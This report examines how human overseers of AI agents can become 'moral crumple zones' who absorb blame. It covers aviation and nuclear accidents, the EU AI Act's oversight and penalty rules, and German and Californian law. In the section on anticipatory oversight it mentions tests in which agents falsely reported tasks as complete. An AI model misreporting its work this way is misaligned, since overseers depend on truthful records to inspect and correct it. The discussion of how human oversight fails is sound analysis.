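# Human overseers of AI agents and the moral crumple zone: who takes the blame when an agent fails

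## What is a moral crumple zone, and who oversees an AI agent?

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea from accidents in aircraft and power plants, and writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to workers who supervise AI systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a chatbot recommends a drug that the patient should not have. The nurse whose job is now to check the chatbot misses the error and takes the blame.

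That chatbot only recommends, whereas an AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or making payments, without a person choosing each step. A hospital's agent might check the stock, write the order and send it to the pharmacy, while a nurse has a button to approve or halt it. The nurse is a designated overseer, a named person whom the law or an employer assigns to monitor an AI system and step in when needed.

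The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person using the system under its own authority in professional activity, which in the nurse's case is the hospital. This report also uses "designer", which is not a term from the Act, for whoever decides how the system works and what the overseer can see and do. The designer is usually the provider, but a hospital that hides an alert from the nurse's screen is also making a design decision.

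Organisations appoint overseers partly to prevent harm and partly to have someone who answers for it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) give both purposes for safety-critical work, where overseers are meant to reduce risk and "to ensure responsibility in case something goes wrong". MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group also advised companies in September 2026 to name an accountable human for every decision, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). They then recommended sharing responsibility among the developers, the company using the agent and the people who set its scope. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than sharing responsibility.

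### From autopilot lawsuits to a general idea

The idea grew out of research on aviation. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) reviewed American court cases, regulations and accident reports and found that legal responsibility had mostly not shifted to autopilot makers as autopilots took over more of the flying. In *Klein v. United States*, a small plane crashed after hitting a large jet's wake turbulence. The plaintiff blamed air traffic control, but the court blamed the pilot, who had left the autopilot off and misused other instruments. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*, an autopilot maker escaped liability for an unguarded switch because its manual had warned that someone might operate the switch by accident. Federal rules also made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Elish and Hwang called the human operator a "liability sponge",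 who absorbs the liability for actions spread across a whole system.

The court cases only partly support the idea of a moral crumple zone. Early suits were typically against airlines, even where people suspected the autopilot. In *Nelson v. American Airlines*, a malfunctioning autopilot threw the plane into a violent manoeuvre and injured a passenger, and a California appeal court required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers. The litigation therefore supports the claim that makers of automation seldom paid, but it is much weaker evidence that individual pilots paid in their place.

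Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zones" in a 2016 Slate article for general readers, *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook*, and defined it fully in a later academic article. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes responsibility "misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over an automated or autonomous system. The metaphor comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human takes the blame and the technology appears faultless. Elish allows that a person may end up in this position by accident or by intention.

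### Three Mile Island

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the technical sequence. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, so the generators could no longer draw heat from the reactor core. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the pipes around the core, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out as steam for more than two hours.

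The operators did not know this. A light in the control room showed only that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and they took it to mean that the valve had shut. They also had no gauge for the water covering the core, since in normal operation the vessel was always full. They judged the level from the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system at the right pressure, and the pressurizer looked full. When the emergency cooling water threatened to overfill it, they cut back the flow. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate because the pressure was low. The water level dropped and the core overheated.

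Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to ending the explanation there. The control room's instruments did not show the state of the plant. A clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks while management kept the reactor running. Workers tested valves under instructions that cut corners to save managers time and money.

Newspapers mostly blamed human error. Two weeks after the meltdown, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story opened by describing operators who had made a small mishap much worse because they "could not tell what was happening in the reactor". It mentioned only in its closing lines that control rooms are often badly designed. Even the presidential commission on the accident, which found systemic problems at the plant, wrote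 that the equipment was good enough to have kept the incident minor if not for human failures.

The most direct evidence that blaming the operators shielded anyone comes from Time's *Human error is to blame*, an article on a report by NRC staff that came out some four months after the accident. It said the findings would be "some comfort to those who design and build reactors". The same article also gives some grounds for blaming the operators, who were short of information but, the investigators found, had refused to believe instruments showing the core getting dangerously hot. The protection also weakened over time. The NRC now attributes the accident to personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures together, and the reforms that followed covered instruments and plant design as well as training. Elish's evidence is about reputation. She traces headlines, official reports and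 a television documentary, but does not follow what happened to the operators' jobs or licences.

### The Therac-25, where the manufacturer took the blame

Elish also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, and patients died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that the previous model had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but AECL left much of their work to software in the new machine. According to Elish, a technician who typed certain commands quickly could trigger a fault that made the machine release radiation while the screen suggested it had not. The technician would then give another dose. A *New York Times* headline in June 1986 attributed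 a death to a "Computer Mistake", and the technicians largely escaped blame.

That outcome took a good deal of work by other people. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, AECL's engineers told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible. In February 1986 the company told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose there was impossible. In March, after an accident in Tyler, Texas, it suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. A second Tyler patient was overdosed in April before anyone found the software fault, and on May 2 the US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective. Leveson and Turner conclude that the users found the problems and forced AECL to respond. If the hospitals had accepted the company's first answers, suspicion could easily have stayed with them.

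Leveson and Turner also call it misleading and even dangerous to blame only a "computer mistake", because managerial and organisational failures lay behind the software error. One person had written the software over several years. In a lawsuit, none of the AECL employees lawyers questioned could describe that programmer's training or experience, and the parties settled before the programmer testified. The company took the blame, but the people who made its decisions stayed largely out of public view.

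From the contrast between her cases Elish draws some conditions under which she expects crumple zones to form:

- **The accident is sudden and public.** Blame then settles before investigators have done their work. By the time newspapers reported on the Therac-25, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. (Elish puts the delay at nearly two years from the first overdose; by Leveson and Turner's dates it was about one.)
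- **The operator can see that something is wrong but is badly placed to fix it.** At Three Mile Island the alarms were ringing, and the operators lacked the information or authority to put things right. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of trouble except patients in pain.
- **The system performs as its makers designed it.** With no defect to point to, the human looks like the only part that failed. Elish puts Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 in this group.

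These expectations come from a few selected accidents, and the last one fits loosely, since a valve that jams open has not performed as designed. They still apply fairly easily to AI agents. An agent that uses a permission it really had to pay the wrong supplier has not obviously malfunctioned, and the log may well show who clicked "approve".

### A three-part test

Elish's definition leaves open how little control counts as "limited" and how much blame is too much. To apply it to a particular failure, one has to establish three things:

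1. The person had little effective control, meaning the knowledge, time, authority and technical means to prevent or stop the harmful action.
2. The person took a share of the blame out of proportion to that control.
3. The blame thereby shielded someone who had more control, such as the provider or the employer.

The Three Mile Island operators largely meet the first condition. They meet the second in the 1979 press coverage, and the third at least for a time. The Therac-25 technicians had even less control, but they were not a crumple zone, because the blame went to the manufacturer.

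Being blamed does not by itself make a careless operator a moral crumple zone. Suppose the hospital's agent shows the nurse a plain allergy warning, with time to read it and a halt button that works, and the nurse approves the order without reading it because the shift is ending. The nurse had effective control and deserves much of the blame. Now suppose the agent sends two hundred orders an hour and puts the warning on a second screen. The nurse may still have been careless, but if nobody blames the hospital and the provider, the nurse takes their share of the blame too. Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018, which Elish also discusses, similarly involved both software failures and a possibly distracted safety driver.

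The shielding condition separates a crumple zone from an ordinary scapegoat. If lightning corrupts the agent's data and everyone blames the nurse, that is unfair, but it doesn't shield anyone who had more control. Proportion is the hardest condition to apply, because no scale converts control into a fair percentage of blame. Reasonable people who agree on all the facts of an accident may still divide the blame differently.

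### Blame, discipline and liability

After a patient comes to harm, the nurse may face blame, discipline or liability. Blame is a judgment by the public, an employer or an official that someone is at fault, and it need not have legal consequences. Discipline is the employer's response, from a written warning to dismissal. Liability is a legal duty to pay damages or bear a penalty. It is civil when the patient sues for compensation, usually by arguing that someone failed to take reasonable care, and criminal when the state prosecutes and seeks a fine or a prison sentence.

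These often fall on different parties. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, so the patient can sue the hospital and the nurse may never pay anything. Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility for one harm, perhaps 10 per cent to the nurse, 50 to the hospital and 40 to the provider. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, which can make it easier to hold a manufacturer liable. None of these rules protects the nurse from dismissal or prison. An overseer might therefore be a crumple zone, taking the blame in the press and at work, while the civil courts make the employer pay.

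Elish's definition mentions legal as well as moral responsibility, but she says her article is about cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. She does suggest that perceptions might affect legal outcomes, because media accounts and official accident reports may influence formal findings, and people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights. Both are plausible, but the article does not demonstrate either in a court judgment. Anyone who says that an overseer is a *legal* crumple zone has to show it separately, by pointing to a verdict or penalty against the overseer and a better-placed party who avoided one.

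### How this differs from a responsibility gap

Philosophers had raised a related worry before Elish. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine keeps learning while in use, its maker and operator can no longer predict or control what it does, so nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. He called this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow similarly argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing.

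In a responsibility gap, nobody can fairly be blamed, whereas in a moral crumple zone at least some of the blame that falls on the overseer fairly belongs to someone else. The underlying disagreement is about how much control designers keep over a system that learns. Elish and Hwang insist that a computational agent is an extension of the engineers and designers who made it, which leaves little room for a gap. If Matthias is right about a particular agent, blaming the nurse is still unfair, but it is harder to say that the provider escaped blame it deserved. One reply is that a provider that cannot predict its agent still chose to release it and chose what the nurse would see.

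Usage of the term is not settled. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) applies "moral crumple zone" to rules that treat agents as if they decide or understand, so that accountability spreads onto a "non-existent subject". This is closer to Matthias's gap, because the agent absorbs the blame and no human suffers for it. The paper proposes holding the people who configure the agent responsible, with strict liability to stop firms from using its reasoning as an excuse. Confusing the two problems causes practical problems, because a company that fears a gap will want a named human beside every agent. If that human cannot stop the agent, the company has closed the gap by creating a crumple zone.

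## What does the law ask of an assigned overseer, and whom does it hold answerable?

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, but it places the duties on organisations rather than on the person overseeing the system. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign suitable people to oversee it. Once the rules start to apply in December 2027, regulators will be able to fine either organisation for failing in these duties. They will not be able to fine a nurse who oversees an agent as a hospital employee, although a patient, a professional body or a prosecutor might still pursue the nurse under other laws. German law on driverless vehicles, by contrast, gives the overseer personal legal duties.

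### What providers and deployers must do

The provider's duties come from Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood after the July 2026 amendments. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. They must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

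- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

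The last two abilities are harder to provide for an agent than for a chatbot. If the hospital's agent has already sent an order to the pharmacy, halting the agent does not cancel the order. A provider that took "reverse" seriously would probably have to hold some actions until the nurse had seen them, or build a way to undo them.

Article 14, however, lets providers build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider might therefore supply a plain activity log and tell the hospital to have a nurse check every order. The measures must match the system's risks and autonomy, so this would be hard to defend for an agent that sends two hundred orders an hour, but the text does not rule it out. Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a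 database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the system. It must report serious incidents immediately.

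The duty to suspend therefore belongs to the hospital, not the nurse. But the nurse may well notice the danger first, and a hospital that made its nurses wait for a manager's permission to halt the agent would struggle to show that it had given them authority.

Together the two articles cover most of what an overseer needs for effective control. Article 14 deals with knowledge and technical means, and Article 26 with training and authority, but neither mentions time. A regulator could read a time requirement into "effectively" or "necessary support", but a provider and a hospital could meet every listed requirement and still leave the nurse three seconds for each order.

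It is also unclear who should plan an agent's oversight before it starts work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people oversee an agent when they specify its task, while it runs, and when they inspect the results. Article 14 binds providers, but the paper suggests that deployers could have a duty under Article 26 to set the agenda for this oversight. That makes practical sense because the hospital knows which orders are dangerous on its wards, but the hospital would depend heavily on what the provider tells it.

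### Which agents count as high-risk

All of this applies only to high-risk systems, and many agents are not in that class. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act covers agents under its ordinary definition of an AI system, not as a separate category. An agent is subject to the high-risk rules if it meets the usual tests. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

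An agent can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that EU law requires an outside body to assess. Or its use may appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that classification depends on the field of use, not the agent's architecture, so an agent that shortlists job applicants is normally high-risk, while one that uses the same model to pay suppliers or edit code usually isn't. The hospital's agent would count if product law treated it as a medical device needing outside assessment, but an agent that only reordered bandages probably would not.

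A company may still assign a person to oversee its payment agent, but Articles 14 and 26 do not then oblige anyone to give that person a stop button or the authority to press it. The Act also has a broader duty on AI literacy that covers all systems, but the 2026 amendments softened it. Under the new text in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it in any individual.

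General-purpose agents are difficult to classify because their makers sell them for almost any use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification on how the provider presents the product. If the instructions, contracts and advertising describe a broadly useful system and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider could not avoid this by forbidding recruitment in the terms of service while its sales material showed the agent ranking candidates. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads the draft as making general-purpose systems high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials.

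If the final guidelines keep this approach, many off-the-shelf agents will be high-risk by default. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for.

A deployer can also become a provider. Under Article 25, if a company uses an agent to sort CVs and the agent's maker did not intend it for high-risk use, the company takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes and give technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the company would have to build effective oversight into an agent it did not design,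 with less help from the agent's maker. It might still get some information through a separate rule, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components.

### When the duties start

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

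A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), explains that the provider can keep selling new units of the same model as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. Companies update agents often, so the exemption may not last long for agents, but that depends on which updates count as significant.

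The Omnibus also moved machinery onto a separate list of products to which Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly. The Commission must write requirements reflecting Article 14 into machinery law by August 2028, but this instruction does not mention Article 26. AI-controlled factory machines may therefore be designed for human oversight without a matching rule that employers must assign competent people to oversee them, although ordinary workplace safety law still applies.

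### Whom regulators can fine

Article 26 does not support the conclusion that the named overseer becomes legally responsible for the system. The penalties in Article 99, which *Chapter XII* reproduces with the 2026 amendments, apply to "operators". The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. An employee who oversees a system for a deployer is none of these.

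| | Main oversight duties | Maximum fine for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Build and supply a system that people can effectively oversee | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Deployer | Assign competent, trained, authorised and supported people; monitor the system; suspend it if it presents a risk | The same |
| Overseer employed by the deployer | None | None |

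For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Article 14 is not on the list of provisions that carry fines, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) connects it to fines through Article 16, which carries a fine and requires providers to meet the high-risk requirements, including Article 14.

Individuals are safe from these fines unless they are deployers themselves. An individual can be a deployer when using the system under their own authority in professional work. A self-employed doctor who runs a high-risk agent in a private practice is both deployer and overseer, and owes the Article 26 duties personally. A nurse employed by a hospital uses the agent under the hospital's authority, so the exception should not apply to the nurse.

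The AI Act neither creates nor removes the personal risks that employees face. An injured patient may prefer to sue the hospital, through vicarious liability, or the manufacturer, under the EU's Product Liability Directive, but the nurse can still face a negligence claim, dismissal or, in the worst cases, prosecution. A professional body can also restrict the nurse's right to practise.

The EU AI Act might make moral crumple zones somewhat worse. Under Article 99, authorities setting a fine consider how responsible the operator was, given its technical and organisational measures, and whether the breach was intentional or negligent. A hospital, which also keeps the logs, will naturally produce the nurse's training certificate and the document giving the nurse authority to halt the agent. Those records help to show that the hospital did its duty, but a court or an employer could later use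 them as evidence that the nurse had what was needed to prevent the harm.

But the same duties can also help the nurse. If the hospital cannot produce a training record, or if the logs show orders arriving every few seconds, the nurse has good evidence that the hospital failed first. The Act does not itself make this a defence in an employment tribunal or a negligence case, but it gives the nurse's lawyer a published standard to compare the hospital with. How much that helps depends on national law.

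### What protection the overseer gets

Articles 14 and 26 do not protect the overseer's job. They require that the overseer be able to override the system and have the authority to do so, but neither forbids an employer to punish someone for using that authority too often. An employer that dismissed a nurse for halting the agent would arguably show that the nurse never had real authority, and so risk a fine for breaching Article 26, but the fine would not restore the nurse's job. The EU's Platform Work Directive, by contrast, expressly protects people who oversee automated systems on labour platforms from dismissal for doing that work.

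The Act does protect whistleblowers. Article 87, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* page, applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. Protection against retaliation for such reports starts on 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It covers a nurse who reports that the hospital is breaking the Act. A nurse who only presses the stop button, or who misses an error and takes the blame for it, has not reported an infringement.

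The protection is even weaker until the rules on high-risk systems start to apply, because until then a hospital that gives its overseers no training is not infringing Article 26, and there is no breach of that article to report. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page also describes the Commission's reporting channel as a service for people professionally connected to providers of certain models and systems, which would not obviously include a nurse at a hospital that had only bought such a system.

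### What the automation bias clause requires

Article 14 mentions automation bias, apparently in recognition that overseers are fallible. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers only to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system. The clause does not expressly require anyone to reduce that tendency, and it places no duty on the overseers themselves.

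Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a simple notification requirement. A sentence in the manual, or a banner on the nurse's screen, would then be enough. They argue for a stricter reading in which providers would have to take measures that make over-reliance less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

Their second criticism is that the clause binds only the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. Research on automation bias also points to tiredness, workload, training and the working environment, most of which the deployer controls. Even an excellent warning may not help a nurse whom the hospital has put on a double shift. Laux and Ruschemeier think the words "competence", "training" and "support" in Article 26 could plausibly be read as placing a parallel duty on deployers, but the article does not mention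 automation bias, so a deployer could dispute that reading.

Proving a breach would also be difficult. One wrong approval does not show automation bias, because the nurse might have erred for another reason. Psychologists usually detect the bias in experiments over many decisions, and rerunning a hospital's oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseer was told and check decision timestamps for signs of inattention.

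In some fields, people disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which ten women and ten men apply for a job and the system invites three women and four men to interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, and the provider's documentation treats anything below 80 per cent as a sign of unfairness. The employer may still consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed statistical threshold. If an overseer lets the shortlist through, it is hard to say whether she deferred to the machine or reasonably disagreed with the provider's test.

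Under the strict reading, providers and deployers must effectively enable awareness, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias could then itself count as evidence that they failed to do so. The nurse's habit of clicking "approve" would become part of the case against the provider and the hospital. Under the weak reading, the same habit looks like the nurse's failure to heed a warning. No court has yet had to choose between the two readings, since the article does not apply until December 2027.

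Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that putting a human in the process changes how the law classifies a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score could count as an automated decision under data protection law if the decision on a loan depended decisively on it, even where a person formally had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions.

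### Germany's technical supervisor

Road vehicles, like machinery, are on the AI Act's separate list, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to driverless cars. A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas and created the role of *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. The statute defines this supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and authorise manoeuvres for it.

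Suppose a parked lorry blocks the lane and a driverless shuttle could pass only by breaking a traffic rule. The shuttle must bring itself to a safe stop, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must then assess the proposal, and must approve it if the data allow a judgment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The supervisor has other duties too:

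- deactivating the autonomous driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary;
- assessing signals about the vehicle's technical condition and taking any safety measures they call for;
- contacting the passengers without delay when the vehicle puts itself into a safe stop.

These are personal duties of a kind that the AI Act does not impose, but they are fairly narrow and mostly arise when the vehicle sends a signal. The vehicle must be able to drive without permanent monitoring. It must also alert the supervisor early enough for them to act, a requirement missing from Articles 14 and 26. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stop safely. It must also stop if the radio connection fails.

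The companies also keep legal duties of their own. The keeper, usually the firm that operates the vehicle, must maintain it and make sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risks and offer training that covers the supervisor's role.

Civil liability falls first on the keeper, who is strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes. The 2021 law capped this liability at €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, double the ordinary limit. The supervisor is liable only for carelessness, under the general rules of tort. After an accident, German law presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The supervisor is not a driver, so on the usual reading an injured person has to prove the supervisor's fault. The keeper must also buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor.

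On paper, the German supervisor has more legal duties than an overseer under the AI Act and better protection against paying for a mistake. The insurance covers claims for damages but not a criminal conviction, and a supervisor who carelessly approved a fatal manoeuvre could face prosecution. The statutory list of duties might make that prosecution easier because it specifies what the supervisor should have done, but it would also help a supervisor who had done everything on the list.

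### California's licensed reviewers

Health plans and insurers already commonly use AI to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect on January 1, 2025, bars them from letting the AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision.

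California's law places the duty on the insurer, as the AI Act does on deployers. The state regulator can impose administrative penalties on health plans, and a wilful violation by a plan is a crime. The reviewer remains answerable to a licensing board. California's law is more specific than the AI Act about what the human has to do. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A health plan breaks the law if its doctors sign the AI's proposed denials without opening the patient's file, however well qualified those doctors are.

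## Can an overseer control an agent well enough to be fairly blamed?

Overseers deserve blame only for failures they could reasonably have prevented. A doctor who signs an insurer's denial without opening the patient's file could have read it, but someone overseeing an AI agent may have had no chance to check its work, because the agent acted too fast, showed too little of what it was doing or asked for approval too often. Recent experiments suggest that people who check agents miss a great deal.

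### When blame is fair

Philosophers generally hold that a person needs some access to knowledge of a danger, and some control over it, before anyone can fairly blame them. For an overseer this comes to three conditions:

1. The overseer could have known about the danger.
2. The overseer could have prevented the harm.
3. The overseer had a fair chance to do so, with enough time, rest and training, and without having to risk their job.

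Most of the disagreement is about the third condition. Suppose a warning about a patient's allergy appears on the nurse's screen for three seconds before the hospital's agent sends the order. The nurse could have read it and pressed the halt button, so the first two conditions are met. But few people could catch every such warning through a long shift, and a nurse who misses one has done about as well as anyone would.

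Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a similar list of requirements for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. An overseer can lack any of the first three through no fault of their own, but a nurse who approves orders without checking them to spite a manager is at fault for lacking the fourth. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the agency to do so.

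### Earlier fault

An overseer who has no control at the moment of harm may still deserve blame for having given it up. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot brake, but could have pulled over when they started to nod off. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing" because it traces the blame back to an earlier choice. By the same reasoning, a nurse who mutes an agent's alerts at the start of a shift to get some peace cannot later use the lack of an alert as an excuse.

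The argument works only if the overseer made the earlier choice and could foresee where it might lead. If the hospital muted the alerts, or put the nurse on a double shift, the earlier fault is the hospital's.

Software developers often make choices like this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 per cent of users have switched these prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. A developer who does this and then loses a database bears some of the blame. How much depends on how effective the prompts were as a safeguard, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that people who read them rarely stop a command.

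Inattention is harder to judge, because people drift without deciding to. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues that people who passively monitor a mostly reliable system disengage and look for stimulation. On this view, a regulator who requires the task is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Ben Green makes a related argument against oversight policies in general. Htin's argument is convincing about attention that fades over hours, but less so about someone who picks up a phone, as the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash allegedly did, because a person can decide not to do that. The employer may still share the fault if it knew that monitors get bored and did nothing.

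### Can preparation replace control in the moment?

If an agent acts too fast to supervise, a person might still control it by preparing well. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that approving every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and that studying the pattern of its actions afterwards may be too late to prevent the harm. It therefore proposes that the person who delegates the work write a "normative agenda" in advance. The agenda covers what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. The person then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

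The paper's example is an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, the refusal is sensible on its own, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students asking for supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. Someone approving the refusals one at a time would not have noticed this pattern. An instruction to protect supervision time, followed by a weekly review of the refusals, might well have prevented it.

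The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. The paper replies that an opportunity to take precautions beforehand also counts. The head of the group therefore remains answerable even for a harm she could not have foreseen on the day.

If the overseer is answerable, the people affected, such as the students, may demand an explanation from her. She might justify what happened by showing that the agent did nothing wrong, or excuse it by accepting that her instructions had a gap but showing that she could not reasonably have known about it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

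Preparation can therefore replace control in the moment, but only for the person who prepares. The nurse did not write the hospital agent's instructions and probably cannot change them, so the nurse has no opportunity to control the agent either in advance or in the moment. The paper divides responsibility similarly. Whoever sets the agenda is responsible for omissions and careless inspection, while the provider is responsible if the system cannot follow the agenda.

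A prepared overseer still has to react. The agenda has to say when the agent should call a person back, and that person will then have to decide at short notice. Inspection also depends on truthful records, and the paper cites tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when the system showed that they weren't. It concedes that agendas and inspection logs can end up being just for show, and concludes that organisations should put off using an agent where the technology cannot support real inspection and revision.

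### How control wears away

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents damages, in several ways, the abilities that oversight requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). It connects decades of research on automation to AI agents and reports no new experiment.

People who watch for rare faults get worse at noticing them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Automation bias adds to this and affects even alert people. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot guide during a simulated fire, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked.

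A sudden handover makes both problems worse. In Htin's account of the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, the automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots, used to a reliable system, went minutes without checking the engines. When the autopilot switched off, they knew too little about the aircraft's state to recover. An overseer is in much the same position when an agent works alone for an hour and then hands over an emergency to resolve.

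Skills fade more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that the better a machine works, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. A nurse who has not worked out a dose by hand for two years is poorly prepared to spot a wrong one. Evidence on AI agents in particular is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on a brain-scan study of people writing essays with a chatbot, which is weak evidence of whether someone would catch a dangerous command.

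Approval fatigue sets in when overseers get many requests and nearly all are harmless, so they learn to click without reading. Some actions also finish before anyone could stop them. In the Uber crash, the car first warned its driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which Chiodo and colleagues point out is roughly human reaction time. An agent can send a payment or delete a folder about as quickly.

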